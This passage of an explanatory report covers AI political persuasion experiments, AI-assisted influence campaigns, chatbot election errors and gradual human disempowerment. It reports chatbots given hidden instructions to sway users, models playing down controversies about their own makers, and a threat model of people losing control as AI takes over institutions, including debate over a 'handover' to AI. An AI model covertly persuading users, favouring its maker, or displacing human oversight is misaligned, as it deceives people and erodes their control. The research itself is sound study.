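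The 2040 plan tries to prevent this by publishing research and allowing dozens of companies to reach the frontier. But publication would also help secret projects, and inspectors would have many more developers to watch. If the deal then collapsed, the race would resume with dozens of companies, rather than a handful, close to superintelligence.

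## Can AI systems change what the public believes and demands?

In a democracy, a lasting slowdown probably needs public support, and many people now get political information from AI. AI could change what they want in four ways. Campaigns and companies could use chatbots to persuade people in conversation. They could also use AI to produce political messages so cheaply that they crowd out everyone else's. People could come to rely on a few AI assistants and pick up their errors and biases. And fake evidence could become so common that people stop trusting real evidence. Researchers have mostly studied the first of these, and they find that AI is very persuasive once someone starts discussing politics with it, but that such discussions seldom happen outside experiments.

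### Persuasion in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with tens of thousands of British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with a model instructed to change their minds, and then rated the statement again. On average, the models moved people by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The most persuasive combination of model, instructions and training would move people by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among those who had disagreed at the start. Among participants contacted again a month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

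The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. A model told to use facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model personal information about the user, the kind of targeting many people fear most, added less than half a point. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

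Training for persuasion also made models more persuasive. Hackenburg's group trained one model to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to pick the best of at least 12 replies from another. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, about the same as that of a much larger OpenAI model. A group with little money could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without the help or permission of a leading company.

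More persuasive models were often less accurate, probably because a chatbot that has to keep producing facts runs out of good ones. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o made accurate claims 62 percent of the time when instructed to use facts, and 78 percent of the time otherwise. But the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News that "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth" (*Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*). When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better.

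People's views of candidates are harder to change. Hause Lin, Rand and others tested this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* in December 2025, by randomly assigning 2,306 Americans to a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 presidential election. After about six minutes of conversation, people who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved toward that candidate by just under four points at most on a 100-point scale, according to Petrova's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* (2025). The effect was around 10 points in Canada and Poland. Roughly a third of the effect lasted more than a month. In all three countries, chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more false claims, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

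AI can also out-persuade expert debaters. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and had three weeks' notice, but AI still shifted people's views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Eight hours of coaching, including practice against the AI, did not close the gap. The debaters drew level only when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as they did. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. All these contests were in text, so they don't show that AI would win a televised debate.

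### What four points mean for an election

A shift of four points on a 100-point scale changes a person's vote only if they were already within four points of the middle. In a polarised election most people are near one end of the scale or the other, so a four-point shift does not mean that 4 percent of people change their vote.

Suppose 2 percent of voters favor the other candidate so slightly that a four-point shift would win them over. If 5 percent of the voters in a race with three million votes have such a conversation, 3,000 of them switch. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin moves by 6,000 votes, or 0.2 points. If the conversation takes place a month before the election and a third of the effect lasts, the margin moves by only about 2,000 votes. A rival campaign with its own chatbot could offset some of that.

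This is still a large effect by campaign standards, because advertisements change attitudes so little. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven leading models all changed attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did. Claude models were generally the most persuasive and Grok was consistently the least.

Small shifts in opinion matter more on issues where few people have firm views, because more people are near the middle. Many people have not thought much about how governments should regulate frontier AI, so their opinions about it are probably easier to change than their choice of president.

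### Why paid experiments overstate the danger

Participants in these experiments were paid to discuss politics with a chatbot. Ordinary users can close the window, and most never raise the subject. In the last week of September 2026, about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent were requests for a voting recommendation. People who do discuss politics with a chatbot are probably unusually interested in politics, and such people's views tend to be the hardest to change.

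Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much a chatbot's covert arguments change its users' political views. They recruited 3,160 registered voters to use a general-purpose chatbot they had built, starting with four weeks to get accustomed to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's version had hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used an ordinary version, and some of them then had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

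| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Change in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Change on a five-point scale | 0.05 points | 0.49 points |
| Change in an imagined yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Median words on basic income per conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Increase in users' sense that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

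A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. The open conversation had about ten times the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion. The hidden effect is so small that it might be zero, and weekly surveys during that period did not detect it. The 21-point change looks large partly because the calculation treated a neutral answer as a vote against basic income, so a one-step move along the scale could change a person's vote.

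Hidden persuasion failed partly because the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economic news story and suggested topics to everyone's home page, but 40 percent of the group still never saw a mention. The hidden arguments were also much weaker than a sustained argument, because each was only a sentence or two in an answer about a topic such as household budgets. Even among people who received them, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation.

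The users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, so a company that tried this would risk losing customers. If the company made the chatbot argue more forcefully, outsiders could more easily catch it by regularly asking the chatbot the same questions and comparing its answers.

In some ways, the study probably understates what a determined company could do. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could train a model to persuade. The study also lasted only eight weeks, while people may use one assistant for years. In other ways, the study made persuasion easier than it would normally be, because participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week and few Americans have strong views on basic income. The result makes a secret takeover of public opinion through today's chatbots look unlikely,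 though a one-point shift could still decide a close vote.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) finds that a chatbot changes fewer minds if users know beforehand that it is meant to persuade them. People are also harder to persuade when they think a chatbot is politically biased, according to *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*. But awareness protects people only partly, since the users in the open conversation could plainly tell what the chatbot was doing and still changed their views a lot.

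### Getting people to act

Changing opinions may be less important for AI policy than getting people to act on the opinions they have. Most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, but hardly any of them base their vote on it.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to persuade 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament. To sign, participants had to enter their names and email addresses on a separate website. A conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

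The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Giving people facts was among the best ways to change their opinions, but it produced the fewest signatures of the eight approaches in the second experiment. Helping people plan when and how they would act, or asking for a small commitment and then a larger one, produced more signatures. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already sympathised with the cause.

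This should help campaigners for slower AI, who have many sympathisers but few activists. It could equally help AI companies, which together have more than a billion users and could ask those users to write to legislators, as Uber and TikTok have done. However, signing a petition is easy, and these participants, too, were paid to have the conversation. Nobody has shown that a chatbot can make people care enough about AI to base their vote on it.

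### Messages that cost almost nothing

Bai, Voelkel and colleagues found in three experiments with 4,829 people that short AI-written messages changed views on several policies, including divisive ones like a carbon tax (*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, 2025). A campaign could now use AI to write a thousand versions of such a message for a few dollars, but it would still have to get people to read them.

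In October 2026, OpenAI said it had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. By its account, the Russians had set up a fake research centre in Latin America, staffed by local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to forge "leaked" documents. Some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranians invented seven journalists, whose names appeared on nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention. Both campaigns did best when they borrowed credibility from what looked like real institutions, a tactic that long predates AI. OpenAI can only report the operations it catches on its own systems, so more successful ones may exist.

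American campaigns have used AI much more openly. By Poynter's count, they and their allies spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterms, over 3,000 times as much as in 2024. Republican-affiliated groups paid for about 90 percent of the advertisements. The Wesleyan Media Project found 220 videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October, and more than 70 percent of them did not disclose this. Some used AI only to replace stock footage, while one showed a Texas Senate candidate giving a speech that never took place.

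The $187 million covers showing the advertisements, not making them, and does not measure how well they worked. Republicans lost both houses of Congress, but they might have lost by more or by less without AI. AI's low cost probably helps small campaigns most, since large ones could always afford film crews.

AI-written messages may influence officials more than voters, because officials often treat the number of letters they get as a sign of public opinion. In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used an early language model to send 1,001 comments to a US government website about a change to health insurance in Idaho. They made up more than half of the comments on the change until Weiss withdrew them. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner later sent about 32,000 emails to American state legislators, some written by students and some by AI. The legislators answered the AI's emails almost as often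 as the students'.

In 2025, Southern California's air-quality agency received more than 20,000 comments opposing a plan to phase out gas heaters, according to the Los Angeles Times. The comments were sent through a company that advertises an AI-powered platform. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written the comments. The agency's board rejected the plan by 7 votes to 5. It is unclear how many of the comments AI wrote, or whether the campaign changed any board member's vote.

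Agencies may respond by ignoring public comments. That would do little harm to companies, which can send lobbyists, but it would do a good deal of harm to people who have no other way to reach a regulator. If a rule on frontier AI received a million plausible letters on each side, officials would learn very little about what the public wants.

### Relying on a few assistants

A widely used chatbot could give millions of people the wrong date for an election in private conversations, where nobody else sees the mistake. A newspaper that prints the wrong date misleads only its own readers, and other newspapers may correct it.

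Shortly before the midterms, a consulting firm working for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on practical questions about voting. McQue (2026) reported the results for NPR, the American public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In October, 13.9 percent of the answers were wrong or out of date, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) gives error rates of one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its interface for developers, but the non-profit says it got similar results on the website. In a separate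 test, NPR got four of five chatbots to list candidates to vote for.

*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) examines more than 3,000 guides that six chatbots wrote for addresses in every American county. ChatGPT invented a Senate race in Missouri, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. Many of the errors came from websites that seemed to be partly AI-generated, so one AI system can repeat another's mistakes.

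According to a survey Schaul and Duncan cite, two in five Americans had used AI to look up election information. Only a tiny share of Claude conversations concern elections, but both findings can be true because someone can ask a chatbot hundreds of questions and only one about voting. Even one wrong answer could stop someone from voting, though such mistakes don't systematically favour slower or faster AI.

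Deliberate bias would be a greater threat. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* reports that a few exchanges with a politically slanted chatbot shifted people's opinions, although the researchers measured only the immediate effect. Clumsy bias is much easier to notice than what a chatbot leaves out. In May 2025, for example, users quickly saw that something was wrong when Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began to bring up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in response to questions about baseball.

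### Could AI change what people think about AI?

AI companies have an interest in how people feel about AI. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) finds that some companies' models play down controversies about their own makers. Users can't detect this bias in normal conversation because it shows up only in statistical tests of many answers. Nobody knows whether the companies intended it. If someone asks an assistant about an accident its maker caused, even a mild bias of this kind could make the accident seem less serious, which would make new rules less likely.

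No controlled trial seems to have tested directly whether AI can change people's views on how fast AI should develop or how governments should regulate it. The closest evidence comes from a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, in which participants discussed social media with a chatbot instructed either to present it favourably or to give a balanced view. The favourable version raised participants' opinion of social media by 0.168 standard deviations, and 60 percent of the effect remained three weeks later. This suggests that an assistant could improve people's opinion of a technology if they asked about it, but most people had a stable opinion of AI by 2026, which may be harder to change.

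Using AI could also change people's views without any argument. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) gave some of 1,041 working-age British adults direct experience of generative AI. Those who used it came to see the technology more positively and did not feel more at risk from it, yet they also became more supportive of progressive social policy. So people can both like AI more and want more protection from its effects. A small April 2023 experiment by Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, reported in *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments*, suggests that a first conversation with a chatbot affects how people feel about that chatbot more than how they feel about AI in general.

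Campaigners can use the same tools against the industry. *We've automated x-risk-pilling people* describes a chatbot that tries to convince people that AI could cause human extinction. Some users say it completely changed their minds. But users chose to talk to it, some already agreed with it, and there was no comparison group, so their responses are weak evidence of how it would affect the wider public.

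### When people stop believing real evidence

Felix Simon, who studies AI and news, argues in *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that AI is unlikely to decide elections soon. Simon is more worried that it could steadily erode trust in institutions.

Fakes can cause harm even if nobody believes them, because they make it easier to dismiss something true. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the "liar's dividend". In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a large crowd waiting for Kamala Harris in Detroit was made with AI. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested such denials in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Politicians who dismissed a true story about a scandal as misinformation won back some support when people had read the story, but not when they had seen it on video.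 The experiments ran between 2020 and 2022, before convincing AI video was common, so video may now be easier to deny.

Public distrust of digital evidence could weaken the response to an AI accident. The evidence would mostly be digital, such as server logs, messages and recordings, and the developer would hold much of it. If the public can't tell whether a leaked recording is real, the developer needs only enough doubt to delay a vote until attention has moved on. Distrust therefore favours whoever benefits from doing nothing, which at present means developers who want to continue at full speed. Investigators with a legal right to inspect the original records would help, as they do after plane crashes.

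Distrust could also turn people against AI. People tired of fake videos may want tighter rules on the companies whose tools produce them. Their demands would probably lead to labelling laws before limits on training frontier models.

### Correcting beliefs and finding agreement

The same abilities that make AI effective at spreading propaganda can also make it effective at teaching. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had people who believed conspiracy theories discuss those theories with a chatbot that answered their specific arguments with evidence. Belief in the theories fell by about 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Across nine trials of this kind, the average reduction was 0.45 standard deviations. Whether people knew they were talking to AI did not seem to matter, according to PsyPost's *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies*.

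But *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) shows that AI can also persuade people of false beliefs. Talking with AI therefore doesn't inherently make people better informed, and much depends on who writes the AI's instructions. Corrections also have the problem of limited exposure, since few people who hold a false belief seek out a chatbot to change their minds.

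AI may also help people work out together what they want. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2024 with a system called the Habermas Machine. Members of a small group each wrote down their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age. The system drafted several statements that the whole group might accept, predicted how each member would rank them and chose the one with the broadest support. It then revised that statement in response to the members' criticisms. More than 5,000 people in Britain took part. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

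People can agree on a statement without policy changing. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave people an AI assistant that suggested more constructive wording during arguments about divisive issues. The conversations improved and both sides became more willing to let their opponents speak, but participants' policy positions did not change. On AI regulation, the parties agree about human control but disagree about pace, so a mediator might still find a rule that most people on both sides would accept.

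*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) applies such methods to AI policy, using an AI interviewer that asks people about their opinions one question at a time. A government could interview many thousands of people this way and learn their reasons, which a poll with five answer options can't show. Whoever writes the interviewer's questions and summarises the answers would have a lot of influence over what the public appears to want, so it would help to publish both the questions and the answers.

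### Is AI strengthening or weakening public pressure?

Nobody knows whether AI has made the public more or less likely to demand restraint. The experiments each measure the effect of one conversation or one chatbot, usually on subjects other than AI, and their results can't simply be added together. AI can also have opposing effects, since a chatbot can help someone understand a bill, while fake letters can make it harder for a regulator to notice that person's comment.

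Opinion polls don't settle the question either. The share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI was the same in June 2026 as in the summer of 2023, although far more people were using chatbots in 2026. That share would probably have fallen if AI assistants were making people much more favourable to AI. But it might have risen without them, and polls can't show what people would have thought if nobody had used AI.

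A better test would apply Velez and colleagues' design to AI regulation, and would measure whether people contact a legislator as well as what they think. It should also include people who talk to an AI companion every day. Velez's participants mostly used the chatbot for practical tasks, which gave it few openings to talk about politics. A companion has many more openings when users talk about their jobs, their money and their fears for their children.

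## Could people and governments lose the means to change course?

AI could weaken people's control over its development without changing anyone's mind. People might still want slower or safer AI, but governments and companies might no longer have much reason to listen. Researchers use the term gradual disempowerment for this process, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them in many small steps, without a sudden seizure of power. If it went far enough, it could become irreversible without people noticing.

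### Why institutions serve people, and why they might stop

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) set out the argument in a position paper, *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. It has five steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well today. People steer them on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy. But these systems also depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and consumers, so whoever runs them has to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content.
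2. AI can do more and more of what these systems need people for, and competition pushes companies and governments to use it.
3. As the need for people falls, so does the pressure to treat them well. AI may also pursue what an institution rewards, such as profit or attention, more effectively than human employees did, even where that harms people.
4. Losses of influence in one area make it harder to correct losses in the others.
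5. The loss could become permanent. People need a lot of land and energy to live well, and an economy run by machines could find other uses for both, so the process could end in human extinction.

None of the steps requires an AI that disobeys its owner, which is the main difference from most stories about AI catastrophe.

In the economy, people who lose their wages also lose most of their influence as customers, so companies make less for them. In politics, a government that needs human soldiers has to worry about which orders they will refuse. During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building, an order robots might have followed, and the coup collapsed within days. In culture, songs and political ideas have so far spread only when people repeated them. AI systems that write for each other could spread ideas that don't benefit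 people.

The fourth step matters most for politics, because one part of society often corrects another. In nineteenth-century Britain, writers and reformers publicised conditions in the factories, and Parliament then limited working hours. If AI companies supplied most of a government's revenue and AI produced most of the news, writers would be less able to publicise such problems and legislators would be less able to act on them.

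David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, gave a historical version of the argument in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He thinks democracy spread mainly because countries that educated their citizens and gave them power built better armies and economies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed", he said. Britain fits his account fairly well, since it gave the vote to all adult men and many women in 1918, after four years of needing them as soldiers and munitions workers. New Zealand fits less well, because it gave women the vote in 1893 without that pressure.

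The first step is open to question too. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, objects that the whole framework depends on institutions currently serving people well enough that people can correct them. If institutions serve people worse than Kulveit and colleagues assume, people have less influence to lose but are also less able to stop the decline.

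### A strike against a state that lives on AI profits

In a hypothetical example, a state collects $10 billion a month, $8 billion from taxes on workers and $2 billion from taxes on company profits. AI then replaces most of the workers and makes the companies much richer. The state now collects $20 billion a month, but only $1 billion of it comes from workers.

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
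| Monthly revenue | $10 billion | $20 billion |
| From workers | $8 billion | $1 billion |
| From company profits | $2 billion | $19 billion |
| Monthly loss if half of the workers strike | $5 billion (50%) | $0.5 billion (2.5%) |
| Monthly loss if a quarter of the workers refuse to pay tax | $2 billion (20%) | $0.25 billion (1.25%) |

Before AI, the strike costs the state half of its taxes on both workers and profits, because companies cannot operate without staff. After AI, the strike hardly affects the companies or the taxes on their profits.

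Suppose the strikers want a new pension that would cost the state $1 billion a month. Before AI, refusing costs the state $5 billion a month for as long as the strike lasts, so it has good reason to give in. After AI, refusing costs $0.5 billion a month, so the state can save money by waiting. It then has less reason to grant the pension, even though the pension would take only 5 percent of its revenue instead of 10.

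The leverage passes to the AI companies. If one of them earned half of the AI profits, it could put $9.5 billion a month at risk by threatening to move abroad, nearly as large a share of revenue as the general strike once threatened. The government would then hesitate to slow AI down.

The example leaves out some important sources of power. Citizens can still vote and riot. A few workers might even gain leverage, since electricians who kept the data centres running could cut off most of the state's revenue by striking, at least until robots could do their jobs.

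### The comparison with oil states

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) make a similar argument about money. They compare a future economy run by AI to "rentier states", which live mainly on income from a resource such as oil and depend little on taxing their citizens. Many of these states neglect their people because educating them brings the rulers little. Economists call this the resource curse. The "intelligence curse" would be the same loss of incentive in a country where AI does the work. In their example, parents may always prefer human teachers, but a government that no longer gains from having educated workers has less reason to pay for schools.

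Oil states differ a great deal, however. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar incomes from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, slightly above $8,000 per person, and in each, one autocrat had ruled since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, the political scientists who made this comparison, argue that autocrats with oil share the money when they face a believable threat of revolt.

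Norway is the best-known exception. It has saved its oil money in a fund worth more than $300,000 per citizen, and it remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. It already had a stable democracy and an honest civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but states that were already fairly democratic did not. Some researchers doubt that there is a general curse. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that reliance on oil did not generally make them less democratic.

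A third way out is to diversify. Saudi Arabia is trying to build up other industries before demand for oil falls, and has relaxed some of its restrictions on women at the same time.

Drago and Laine think these escapes will be harder with AI. Rulers of oil states have a reason to develop other industries because oil runs out, but AI won't run out. Oil states also need people as soldiers and officials. A government with AI surveillance and cheap drones might have little to fear from a revolt, so the pressure that helped Omanis could disappear.

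The exceptions are encouraging for rich democracies, which resemble Norway much more than Equatorial Guinea. But Norway has always depended on its citizens economically. Oil supplies about 30 percent of the state's revenue, and most adults have jobs and pay tax. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can survive a windfall, but not that it can survive its citizens becoming economically unnecessary. Qatar may be a closer comparison, since foreigners do most of the work there. Its citizens receive generous benefits but cannot vote out their rulers. People in that position might live very comfortably and still be unable to slow AI.

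### Early signs in pay and taxes

If AI were making workers less necessary, their share of national income should fall. In the United States, that share has fallen to a record low of just under half of gross domestic income. This roughly matches the prediction, but the fall has several other possible causes.

Labor's share of income began falling long before today's AI. It went from about 58 percent in 1970 to about 52 percent in 2012, ten years before ChatGPT was released. Economists have blamed the move of factory work abroad, weaker trade unions and the growth of very large companies that need few employees for each dollar they earn. Any of these could still be pushing the share down.

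AI can also lower workers' share of national income without replacing anyone. When companies rush to buy chips, chipmakers' profits rise, and so does the owners' share. Workers' share of gross income also falls when companies set aside more money for equipment that wears out or becomes outdated, which happens quickly with AI chips. A better test of whether AI is replacing workers would be whether pay and employment fall fastest in the occupations that use AI most. So far output per hour has grown at an ordinary rate, which suggests that AI has not yet replaced workers on a large scale.

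Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their money. They would see a sign of the intelligence curse if the budgets of countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, came to resemble those of resource states such as Saudi Arabia, where oil supplies about 75 percent of revenue. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. The United States is still far from resembling a resource state by this measure. Individual income and payroll taxes brought in more than 80 percent of federal revenue in 2024, although some of that was tax on investments.

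The tax measure is probably the more useful of the two for this argument, because it shows directly how much a government would lose if its people stopped working. But it could lag, since a government may keep taxing wages heavily for years after companies have stopped fearing strikes.

### Why delegation is hard to undo

Officials and managers could also lose control by handing decisions to AI, even if they meant to take them back. One obstacle is that AI can make decisions faster than people can check them. Suppose an agency uses AI to decide 10,000 permit applications a day, and a person can properly check 20 a day. Checking them all would take 500 people. An agency with ten reviewers could check only 2 percent of the decisions, and to return to human judgement it would have to hire hundreds of staff or accept long queues. The gap between machine and human speed is even wider in financial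 markets, where a faulty automated system cost the American trading firm Knight Capital about $440 million in 45 minutes in August 2012.

People also lose skills they do not use. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28 percent of colonoscopies before they began using AI to help, but in only 22 percent of those they later did without it. The study was not a controlled experiment, so something else may have caused the drop, but it is large for a few months. The problem could be worse in offices. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring junior staff first, since AI can do the simplest tasks soonest. But people become senior by doing junior work, so after a decade or two few people may be able to judge what the AI produces.

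Competition makes it hard to return decisions from AI to people. A company that goes back to slower human decisions may lose customers to one that does not, and a general who insists on human approval for every shot may lose to an enemy who doesn't. Both can regret how much everyone has delegated and still be unable to stop unless their rivals do too.

Officials may also be unable to tell whether the advice they get from AI is good. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices, largely because an accounting system called Horizon showed money missing. The system was faulty, but the courts presumed that computers worked properly, and few defendants could prove otherwise. Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions in 2024. An AI that advises ministers on interest rates or war would be much more complex than Horizon, and its errors could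 be harder to find.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described a similar worry at a Federal Reserve event in July 2025. The Washington Times (2025) reported that he imagined AI becoming "so ingrained in society" that people have to rely on it without really understanding what it does. Society could then go in a strange direction, he said, even though nobody meant any harm. He said people were working to prevent misuse and rogue AI, but he did not say the same about this risk.

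Individuals also delegate to AI. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than one in 1,000 conversations were severe cases. Following the AI's advice did not count by itself, since deferring to good advice is often sensible. The paper suggests that such effects could still spread through competition. Before AI replaces people outright, people will compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, more and more of society's important work could drift away from what people want.

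*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's future and any realistic way of regaining it. Delegating a lot to AI doesn't necessarily meet this definition, because people may still have the right to overrule the AI, something to replace it with, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A tax office could test whether it can still manage without AI by doing so for a week each year, as hospitals practise for power cuts, and a ministry could keep a second supplier. These precautions cost money every year and seem pointless until something goes wrong, so governments may well drop them, as they let their stocks of masks run down before COVID-19.

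The hardest part of preventing a loss of control may be noticing it in time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that armies could lose control in steps too small to detect until people have already given up their authority. It recommends following the same systems over long periods, but acknowledges that researchers still need a formal definition of what to look for.

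### The November 2026 dispute among AI leaders

In November 2026 the heads of AI companies argued in public about whether people should delegate in this way. In the Axios report *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) wrote on 25 November that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. They reason, much as supporters of self-driving cars do, that once AI is clearly better at preventing deaths, more people will die if we refuse to let it decide.

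Mills also collected past remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he told the *New York Times* that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases, we really want to turn it over". That month he also said that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries used them first. In a 2024 essay, he described a possible economy in which AI systems give people resources based on what the systems think makes sense to reward, perhaps by rules derived from human values. But he also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

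Anthropic's rivals took the opposite position without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", and Altman said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball of OpenAI called the expectation of a handover a "silent consensus" among people who work on AI safety, but added that not all of them welcome it. Politicians had also begun to notice. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, said that God had given dominion over the Earth to people, "not to robots, not to agents".

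Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. The Straits Times (2026) noted in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* that he had not addressed his earlier remarks.

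Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei mainly distinguished between letting AI govern, which he opposes, and letting it do a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, which he thinks is often clearly desirable. He added that it might make sense to slow or stop some uses, to limit job losses or to restrict how far AI can develop stronger AI by itself. He also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with him.

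Amodei has a point about the slogans, since his competitors also sell AI agents that act with little supervision. His distinction is sensible for cars and drugs but much harder to apply to government, because governing consists largely of tasks. A minister might let AI summarise the evidence, draft the options, predict the effects of each and then recommend one. Each step automates a task, and nobody ever decides to let AI govern, but by the end the minister may do little more than sign. Gradual disempowerment would happen this way, so a promise never to hand over government does little to prevent it.

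### Would voters object in time?

The most obvious objection is that people still have the vote and would use it. Tom Davidson, who wrote the Open Philanthropy report on takeoff speeds, asks in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* why societies could not deal with such problems as they emerge. The November 2026 elections give this objection some support, because voters rejected data centres almost everywhere they had the chance, long before AI had put many of them out of work.

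Duvenaud told Wiblin that he expects voters to object without success. He thinks every politician will promise to protect jobs and keep humans in charge, but once in office they will find that slowing automation puts the country behind its rivals. They will then break the promise, and voters will turn to another party that faces the same problem. He pointed out that nobody held a referendum on whether to build nuclear weapons.

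This claim seems too strong for a country as powerful as the United States, which could tax AI heavily or restrict it for some time without falling behind anyone, and could try to negotiate limits with China. It is more convincing for a small country that imports its AI and competes for investment. If competition is what constrains governments, an international agreement would remove at least part of that constraint.

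His better answer is about timing. He expects the early years to be pleasant for most people, with cheap goods and excellent services, and real hardship to come much later, when the machine economy has grown so large that land or energy becomes scarce. Voters would therefore have the least reason to object when they had the most power. Job losses could disrupt this sequence by hurting people early, while companies and governments still needed many of them.

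Duvenaud also thinks governments might take political freedoms away. If 30 or 40 percent of people had no work, they would have time to block roads and campaign for a larger share of the wealth, and even a democratic government might decide it could not tolerate this. Wiblin saw a tension in the idea that people would lose power by becoming better activists. Duvenaud accepted the description and said governments would crack down because the activism worked. That is possible, but a government that still feared losing elections could instead pay people more.

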